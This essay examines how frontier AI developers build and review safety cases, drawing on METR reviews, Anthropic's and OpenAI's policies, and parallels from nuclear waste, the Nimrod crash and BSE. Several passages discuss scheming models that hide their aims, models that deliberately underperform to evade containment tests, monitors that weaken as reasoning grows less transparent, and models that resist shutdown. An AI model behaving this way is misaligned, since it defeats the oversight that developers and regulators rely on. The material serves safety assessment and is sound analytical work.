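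By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, when nobody yet knows how trustworthy a model is, the company relies mainly on containing and monitoring it. As people give the model more access, its own behaviour becomes a larger part of the argument. OpenAI's internal safety advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

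OpenAI says that several layers of protection make it less dependent on any one of them. The invented developer thought the same until it considered common-cause failures. OpenAI's monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. If training made a model both less trustworthy and less open in its reasoning, two layers would weaken together. OpenAI tests how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release, which should reduce this danger. It also has its strongest models try to break out of their containment, but a model might deliberately underperform to hide its abilities.

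At the end of November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Companies could calculate perplexity in a standard way without asking anyone's opinion, which would avoid some problems with Anthropic's survey. But perplexity, like a capability tier, measures ability rather than risk.

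### What outsiders have checked

METR's review of Anthropic's survey was part of a series. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR saw an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6. It found most of the report's evidence clearly presented but thought more analysis would help in places.

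METR's access for its review of the survey was conditional on a non-disclosure agreement and on Anthropic's right to block publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said it hoped to do without the general veto in future. METR began the review on 6 March and gave Anthropic two versions on 27 April, one on the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. By the time METR (2026) published both on 8 May, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

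The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Since the end of April, it has had the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which gives Anthropic's management less freedom to choose sympathetic ones.

METR has also assessed several companies together, which makes it harder for each company to choose the questions that suit it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had withheld information important to its conclusions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, includes safety cases in its safety framework.

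OpenAI has signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and systems from within. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations have yet to report, so for now the agreements are evidence only that OpenAI has agreed to give outsiders access.

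### Is testing a finished model enough?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on deployment decisions, as has much of the later work. In this approach, a developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, and argues that the model is safe to release because it found none. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to also cover earlier decisions that made the model safer, such as changing its training to limit its weapons-related capabilities, or reconsidering a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

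They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification no longer applies if AI developers don't adopt those industries' methods. They also found a fault in AISI's cyberattack template, which gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

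Feakins and colleagues think careful organisations may matter more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand. They disagree with Hilton and colleagues at AISI, who implied that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. Anthropic's classifier gap supports the view of Feakins and colleagues, because a fault in the company's own safeguards went unnoticed for eleven months.

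Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers read a safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. They say that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But neither point shows that reviewers would be better off without an opposing argument. Ord and colleagues similarly proposed that one team should try to show that a danger is real.

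AI developers have a partial defence against the main criticism, because training can produce abilities that nobody specified, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on tests than one for an aircraft does. Buhl and colleagues said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines apply this idea and call for a safety case before a training run begins. However, they cover only reinforcement learning, and by then the developer has already chosen the model's design and given it most of its knowledge.

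### Thresholds and promises

Collman and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the companies' frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. Under a typical framework, a company trains more capable models until its tests show one has crossed a threshold, and then adds safeguards. For this to be safe, the tests must detect the capability in time, the safeguards must be ready, and the company must be willing to stop if they are not. Anthropic's survey shows how weak the evidence can be when a model is near a threshold.

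The thresholds also need careful wording. The third version of Anthropic's policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that AI capabilities as a whole would have to advance twice as fast. If computing power were scarce, for example, researchers could double their output without doubling the pace of progress. A model could therefore cross the threshold under one reading but not the other.

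The same version of the policy raised doubts about whether a company would stop, because many people had understood earlier versions as a promise that Anthropic would pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the basic principle of the new version.

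Anthropic later made clear that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it has no duty to pause when its policy doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. A safety case should treat a company's willingness to stop as a safeguard that can fail. Companies do sometimes stop. OpenAI paused training in 2026 and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. A reviewer shouldn't assume that any company would accept that disadvantage every time.

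The one clear benefit of the flexible policy has been voluntary disclosure. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, but the August one changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, though he cannot know whether it left out worse ones.

### Can anyone rule out scheming?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, doubts that companies will be able to rule out scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides that it is doing so. He argues this in terms of probability in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025).

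Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and the model then passes all its behaviour tests. A model without hidden aims would always pass, while a scheming model would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises when it is being tested. The reviewer should then put the chance of scheming at about 9%. If a scheming model would pass only 1% of the time, the chance falls to about 1 in 900. Even then, if a scheming model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, the risk from scheming alone would be slightly above the hypothetical developer's limit of 1 in 10,000.

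The answer depends heavily on how often a scheming model would pass the tests, which is very hard to measure. Developers can train models to imitate scheming and see whether the tests catch them, but these models may be easier to catch than one that developed hidden aims during ordinary training.

A control case avoids some of this difficulty because it assumes that the model is scheming. Suppose the safeguards reduce a scheming model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% a year to 0.1%. Even if the reviewer put the chance of scheming at 9%, the yearly risk would be about 9 in 100,000, just under the limit. The developer would then have to defend the 0.1%, which becomes harder as models grow more capable. In its proposal for limits, OpenAI acknowledges that people might struggle to control a system far beyond their understanding, even one built to follow their intentions.

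Greenblatt also thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue for a release may well stop looking for reasons against it. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so they think his complaint is about badly made ones. Their description of good practice is fair, but someone writing a proper safety case still has a motive to argue for release.

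Clymer and other defenders of safety cases value clearer reasoning even where proof is impossible. METR's review of Anthropic's survey is a good example. Because Anthropic had written down its claims and evidence, METR could identify weaknesses in the argument and suggest repairs, such as surveying more people and adding an answer option for probabilities below 1%. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its report to say that one of the 16 employees had never directly answered the most important question.

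## What the finished case may claim

The invented developer has tested its safeguards, estimated its risk and allowed for mistakes in its own argument. It still has to write a conclusion, and its evidence can support a modest claim much better than an ambitious one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between the strength of a claim and readers' confidence in it. Readers will have little confidence in an argument that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but they can more readily believe that the chance of a certain amount of damage is below some percentage.

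A safety case can mislead people without containing a false statement if its evidence supports only a modest claim but its conclusion is worded as if a stronger one had been established.

### Five claims of rising strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result for the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| We looked for a path to the harm and found none | A record of who looked, how they did it and what they could have missed | Not available, because its own risk model describes a path |
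| The failure rate in tests like ours is below a bound | Enough independent tests, with every run reported | Below 0.1% |
| The yearly risk is below a bound if our listed assumptions hold | A risk model and a reason to believe each assumption | Below 2 in 100,000 |
| Counting every doubt we know of, the yearly risk is within a range | Estimates of how likely the argument is to be wrong, and of the risk if it is | About 5 in 10,000, with a wide range |
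| The risk meets the acceptance criterion | A limit set in advance and a risk below it | Fails, because the limit is 1 in 10,000 |

The value of finding no path depends on how good the search was. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a path exists. If the searchers would find an existing path 80% of the time, their failure to find one lowers her estimate to about 17%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, her estimate falls only to about 44%. A developer can measure how often searchers succeed by secretly planting flaws and counting how many they find. The invented developer can claim only that none of its hired attackers got past all three safeguards. It can't claim that it found no path, because it knows that an attacker who did get past them could do great harm.

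The finished case's claim about the failure rate stays close to what the developer observed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". The developer measured that none of 3,000 simulated attacks succeeded. A claim that the safeguards stop real attackers would be useful, but it needs a further argument that real attacks resemble the simulated ones.

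The bound on the yearly risk also depends on the developer's guesses about the other steps, and on attackers having no way around the safeguards. With everything else unchanged, attempts could rise from two a year to ten, or the chance of catastrophe after the safeguards fail could rise from 1% to 5%, before the bound reached the limit.

A conditional claim like this stays true even when its assumptions are false. For example, any system is safe if nobody misuses it. Each assumption therefore needs its own evidence, and the developer should say what would show that the assumption is false, such as a third serious attempt within a year.

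The total of about 5 in 10,000 includes the reviewer's doubt about the whole argument. The other judgements considered earlier gave results from 2.5 in 100,000 to 5 in 1,000. A board can learn from this wide range that the answer depends mostly on how far it trusts the argument. The range doesn't include any doubt that nobody has thought of.

The developer's limit is also open to challenge, since even a risk of 2 in 100,000 would exceed the threshold in the withdrawn HSE guidance. A case can pass because the estimated risk is low or because the limit is too high, and a reviewer has to check which.

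### An honest conclusion

The developer could write:

> This safety case covers one version of our model, used through our own service with all three safeguards running, for twelve months from release. It does not cover stolen copies. We accept that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 3,000 simulated attacks, nobody got past all three safeguards. If those attacks were independent and resembled real ones, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If we also assume two serious attempts a year, and a 1% chance of catastrophe from any attempt that gets past the safeguards, the yearly chance that the model contributes to an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below 2 in 100,000. Both of these assumptions are expert judgements, and with our experts' highest values the figure is 6 in 10,000. Our reviewer sees a 5% chance that this argument is seriously wrong, and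 puts the yearly risk at 1% if it is. That brings the total to about 5 in 10,000. Our limit is 1 in 10,000, so we have not shown that the model is safe enough to release on these terms.

The final sentence means that the developer has not met its burden of proof, not that the model is dangerous. The figures before it show that a second, independent argument would help more than further tests of the same kind.

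### Nuclear waste and the next million years

Engineers who plan to bury nuclear waste have worked on this problem for decades. Spent fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, but nobody has run a repository for even one century. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which takes waste from nuclear weapons work, opened only in 1999.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard for WIPP limits how much radioactivity the site may release over 10,000 years. The chance of releasing more than a set amount must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than ten times that amount must be below 1 in 1,000. According to the rule, proof of this is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", so the evidence must instead give the regulator a "reasonable expectation" that the site will comply.

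The rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, cover a million years, because a court rejected a 10,000-year cut-off in 2004. They describe reasonable expectation in more detail. Analysts may not leave out an important factor just because it is hard to quantify, and they should study the full range of reasonable values as well as the extremes. Analysts may ignore events that have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. "Reasonable" is still vague enough that two careful regulators could disagree about it. But the rules separate how much risk society will accept from how sure the regulator has to be, and AI developers rarely state the second.

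To make the case, analysts list everything that could affect the site and combine the items into scenarios. In one, nothing disturbs the waste; in others, a volcano breaks through the repository or somebody drills into it. Drilling matters most at WIPP, which lies in oil and gas country. Nobody can predict what people will drill for in 5,000 years, so the rules require the operator to assume that drilling continues at the average rate of the past century. The operator also may not count on guards and fences for more than 100 years after closure. The drilling assumption is almost certainly wrong, but it is public, and the operator did not choose it to improve the result. An AI regulator could similarly fix the number of attackers that every developer must assume.

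Another line of evidence comes from the distant past, in what geologists call natural analogues. About two billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon became concentrated enough to start nuclear reactions, and the plutonium they produced decayed almost where it formed. At Cigar Lake in Canada, clay has surrounded a rich uranium deposit for over a billion years, and no radioactive trace of the deposit appears at the surface more than 400 metres above. As an analogue for metal containers, engineers have studied nearly a million iron nails that Roman soldiers buried when they left a Scottish fort in about AD 87. The outer nails had rusted into a crust that protected the ones inside.

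These examples are subject to a selection effect because uranium deposits that dissolved long ago left nothing to study. The surviving deposits show that rock can hold radioactive material for a very long time, but not how often it does.

No single line of evidence is enough, so repository designers combine several barriers with several kinds of argument. Sweden plans to put its spent fuel in copper canisters, packed in clay about 500 metres down in granite. Researchers in Stockholm published experiments suggesting that copper can corrode even in water without oxygen, and the waste company disputed them. In 2018 the radiation safety regulator supported the plan, but an environmental court advised the government not to approve it without more evidence about the canisters. The company supplied more evidence, and the government approved the plan in January 2022.

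Some scientists object that nobody can validate the models behind these cases. The hydrologists Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued this about groundwater models in 1992. In 1994, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz extended the argument in *Science* to numerical models in the earth sciences generally. A model can match every measurement so far because two of its errors cancel out, or conditions may change in ways it doesn't include. Oreskes and her colleagues thought agreement with data could make a model more believable, but that calling it "validated" would lead people to trust its predictions too much.

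Nobody can test a prediction 100,000 years ahead, but shorter tests can still expose a bad model. In 1996 scientists reported traces of chlorine-36 from 1950s bomb tests deep inside Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, which suggested that some rainwater had got there within about 50 years. A later study failed to reproduce the result, but a measurement like this could have proved the models wrong. The International Commission on Radiological Protection has said that nobody can forecast health effects with any certainty beyond several hundred years. It treats calculated doses after that as indicators of safety, which are conditional claims about what would happen if the assumptions held.

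An AI developer could copy the explicit standard of proof and the fixed assumptions, but would have much less reason to be as confident, because an AI system, unlike rock, can change quickly and may find ways around the safeguards.

### Thirty years of safe flying

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, traces the accident back to the 1960s in a speech about the inquiry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The original design and later modifications allowed fuel to reach pipes at about 400 degrees. Crews reported leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard them as normal. From the late 1990s, the air force used the ageing aircraft more heavily.

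The Nimrod had a safety case, completed 18 months before the fire. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

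The inquiry blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about this fire, because leaking fuel can miss a hot pipe for decades and the aircraft was now older and busier than for most of that time. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. On this view, the fault lay in how people applied the method rather than in the method itself.

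In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe, she said, will notice the evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Designers already believe in their own design, so one more argument in its favour adds little. She wanted safety engineers to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

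The Nimrod safety case supports her up to a point, since the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. But people who are sure an aircraft is safe can also search carelessly for hazards. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) supports the use of safety cases, but calls it a valid concern that the people who judge these arguments are fallible and prone to confirmation bias.

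### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had experienced. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he called some of them "fantasy documents", because in them organisations promise control that they have no real basis for expecting. Organisations use these documents mainly to persuade other people, and often themselves, that they can cope.

One of his examples is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The company responsible expected a spill of 200,000 barrels only once in 241 years, and planned to have equipment at the scene within about five hours. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled more than that. The barge that was supposed to carry the equipment was out of service, and help took over 12 hours to arrive.

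Clarke noticed that planners make such documents plausible by comparing the unknown event to a familiar one. American officials, for example, planned for nuclear war as though it would resemble a very large natural disaster. Clarke did not think the planners were usually lying.

Some plans for unprecedented events are more than fantasies, and Clarke's label is easy to apply after a disaster. A fairer test is whether anyone could find a mistake in the document before the disaster. Alaskan officials could have held a surprise drill and found that the barge was not ready. The hypothetical developer's claims about its safeguards pass this test because hired attackers can try to break the safeguards. Its estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe if the safeguards fail is closer to fantasy, since trials can check only parts of it.

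### Recording the objections

One remedy for confirmation bias is to record objections, called defeaters, in the safety case itself. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they challenge. For the invented developer, a rebutting defeater would challenge a claim directly, perhaps by pointing to a test server that has no safeguards. An undermining defeater would challenge the evidence, for example because the hired attackers were less skilled than real ones. An undercutting defeater would challenge the reasoning, for example because even perfect test results don't limit next year's risk if somebody publishes a new method of attack in the meantime.

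Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters, or objections to a claim, central to their Assurance 2.0 method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says that existing safety cases worked well for traditional systems but poorly for machine learning. Under the method, a claim with a defeater attached counts as unsupported, as does everything that depends on it, until the developer refutes the defeater, accepts it as a residual doubt, or changes the argument or the system. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can read the answer.

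Before a developer treats a doubt as residual, Bloomfield and Rushby require it to consider how likely it is to have misjudged the doubt and what the worst consequence would be. Small doubts also add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable when 100 would not. The chance that the invented developer's argument is wrong is enough to put the yearly risk over the limit, so it is far too large to leave as a residual doubt.

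The method also aims for an argument so thorough that no remaining objection could change the decision, and it assumes "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and nobody has that level of understanding of a large language model.

A long list of defeaters can also create false confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure based on the share of defeaters a team has resolved, and notes that researchers have criticised it. Suppose the invented developer has resolved 11 of 12. If the twelfth is that real attackers are more skilled than the testers, it matters more than all the others together. The developer could also improve its score by adding trivial objections and answering them.

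### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of AISI's template for an argument about cyberattacks. In this part, the developer promises to take its AI system offline within seven days if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to remove the system. These steps and the conditions they rely on make seven parts, one of which is a prediction that executives would switch off a product that earns money. To be 95% confident in the promise, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% confident in every part.

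The template also has a circular problem. It relies on monitoring because nobody can test a system against attacks that don't exist yet. But monitoring may miss some new attacks, and to judge how much that matters, the developer has to estimate the damage from attacks it can't describe.

Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for such doubts using a panel of 50 copies of a language model, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives against shutting down a system are a valid objection. On 100 older forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on the website Metaculus. Other people can repeat this procedure more easily than one that uses human experts. But copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

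Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined 12 methods for combining such numbers and found that all could give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues had used two formulas from Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use. Both formulas treat every part of an argument as necessary, so adding a well-supported but slightly uncertain claim lowers the score, and deleting evidence can raise it.

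Their newer method accounts for how the parts of an argument support each other. Suppose a reviewer is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three independent claims. Her confidence in the conclusion is 61% if it needs all three claims, and 99.7% if any one is enough. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day promise using the original study's illustrative figures, its score stayed at about 22% because each step depends on the one before.

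They use these scores mainly to compare parts of an argument and find the weak ones. If the conclusion is about a probability, they advise stating the number in the claim and arguing for it there, as the invented developer did with its yearly risk.

### Challenge and dissent

The people who write a safety case can't easily stop wanting it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues would therefore give other people the opposite goal, as a court does with the prosecution and the defence. The writers first challenge their own work, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't write it then look for more faults, followed by outsiders. In one review of a missile defence system, outsiders discovered that it was vulnerable to accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

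The two sides' biases will cancel out only if both have similar skill, time and access. A developer may spend a year on its case and give the reviewer three weeks with a shortened version. A court also has a judge who works for neither side, whereas an AI company may appoint the challenger and then decide who won. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the main dangers. Britain later set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the defence ministry's procurement body.

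Haddon-Cave also recommended making the document a short "risk case", written in plain language by the organisation that runs the system instead of by contractors. He valued having someone in meetings who asks awkward questions, because agreement can be falsely reassuring. A shorter document is easier to challenge, though one about a frontier AI model may have to leave out details that a specialist needs.

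Publishing disagreements makes them harder to ignore. The NRC has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a decision, and can make their objections public. Suppose a second reviewer of the invented case thinks there is only a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and puts the yearly risk at 0.1% if it is. His total is about 3 in 100,000, which is within the limit. If the developer published both opinions rather than an average of the totals, its board could see that the reviewers accept the same test results and disagree about two judgements.

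Dissent about biological weapons may contain details that would help an attacker. A developer could send the full dissent to a regulator and publish the dissenter's estimate with a general explanation. But reviewers who hope for more work from the developer may keep their doubts to themselves, so a lack of published dissent is weak evidence that everybody agreed.

### A checklist for reviewers

- Which of the five claims does the conclusion make, and does the evidence support that claim or only a weaker one?
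- Would the search for dangers have found a flaw that somebody had planted?
- How many test runs did the developer start, including any that it abandoned?
- Who chose each assumption, and what would show that it has failed?
- How likely is the harm if the main argument is wrong?
- Did the developer set its limit before it saw the results?
- Which doubts remain, and who has accepted responsibility for them?
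- Who tried to show that the system is dangerous, how much access did they have, and may they publish what they found?
- What did the developer change because of the safety case? If it changed nothing, it may have made the decision first and written the case afterwards.

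## Telling boards, regulators and the public

Most people affected by the invented developer's decision will never read its safety case. They will hear a sentence or two about it, and whoever writes those sentences faces a dilemma that Giddens described in 1998. Officials have to decide what to say before anyone can know how things will turn out. If they publicise a danger and little happens, people accuse them of scaremongering, and if they say there isn't much risk and turn out to be wrong, people accuse them of a cover-up.

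A successful warning can also remove the evidence that it was needed. Giddens gives the example that if governments frighten people into safer sex and AIDS then spreads less than predicted, the public asks why it had to be frightened.

The dilemma is worse for rare catastrophes. Suppose an expert says, correctly, that a chemical plant has a 1% chance of exploding this year. There is a 99% chance that nothing explodes, in which case she looks like an alarmist and a rival who called the plant safe looks sensible. The outcome is therefore a poor test of either claim. A fairer test is whether the evidence at the time supported the claims, but people can check that later only if the experts gave numbers and reasons.

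### British beef

In 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it "most unlikely" that the cattle disease BSE would affect human health, but added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this was wrong. Over the next few years, ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of ten cases of a new and fatal human brain disease.

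Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE reported in 2000 that the government had not lied. It had believed the risk to humans was remote and had worried about an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and said the public felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to humans.

In 2000, epidemiologists writing in *Nature* calculated that the human disease might eventually cause anything from 63 to 136,000 cases. Fewer than 200 people have died of it in Britain. A newspaper that printed only the higher figure could now be accused of the opposite fault, scaremongering, although the true number so far is well inside the range. Quoting only half of either the Southwood report or the *Nature* paper hides how careful it was.

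### The row over AI companies' warnings

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. That month, both also announced that they had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Daily Sabah reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, thought the companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like "pre-IPO marketing".

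The suspicion grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for more caution. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* quotes market analyst Harrison Rolfes, who thinks large AI companies use safety as a "moat" against smaller rivals. In the same article, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as military AI.

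In October, Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The senator could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*).

Six weeks later, Anthropic faced the opposite charge. A statement quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public. The signatories, listed by Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's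 *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

The two charges are compatible, because a company could exaggerate both the danger of AI in general and the safety of its own work.

The companies' replies mostly concern their sincerity. In CBS News' November 2025 *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims, and that others would depend on the future, but "we're calling it as best we can". In September 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn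 IPO?* treated his remark partly as a dig at Anthropic, since OpenAI was unlikely to be ready to list before 2027 anyway.

A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and a frightening warning can put investors off as well as attract them. A more useful test of candour is how much a statement harms the company making it. Saying that AI is dangerously powerful does a company little harm and can double as an advertisement. Anthropic's admission that it had missed a gap in its own classifiers for eleven months is better evidence of candour, because it gave customers and rivals a specific reason to doubt the company.

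### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public in October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It says that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models could resist being shut down, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. SpaceX's prospectus devotes 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

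American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, so the page count need not reflect unusual honesty or unusual danger. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told the Hindustan Times that once the regulator signs off on Anthropic's disclosures, they limit the company's liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list anything that could go wrong but little reason to say how likely it is. A safety reviewer can check the prospectus for hazards missing from a safety case, but can't get their probabilities from it.

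### What people hear in "unlikely"

Writers often prefer to express a probability in words rather than numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives such words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what probability they thought sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports conveyed. Readers gave answers closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended, taking "very unlikely" to mean something more probable and "very likely" something less probable. Their readings of different terms overlapped a great deal, and giving them the panel's table of terms and matching probabilities helped only slightly. *Guidance on Communication of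 Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, summarises this research.

Probability words work better with the numbers printed beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) on 924 people, using terms from American intelligence reports. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time when the text gave the range in brackets, and 32% of the time when they saw no numbers. Putting the numbers in a table one click away, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference.

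Experts also disagree about these words. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought an avalanche was "likely" if it would happen on 8 slopes out of 100. Forecasters may reasonably consider 8% high for an avalanche, and a biosecurity specialist might think the same of a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

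The climate panel's scale is also too coarse at low probabilities for a safety case. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. That includes the invented developer's limit of 1 in 10,000, its reviewer's total of 5 in 10,000, and a risk of 1 in 200, which is fifty times the limit.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may worry that giving a range will make it look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point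 scale.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
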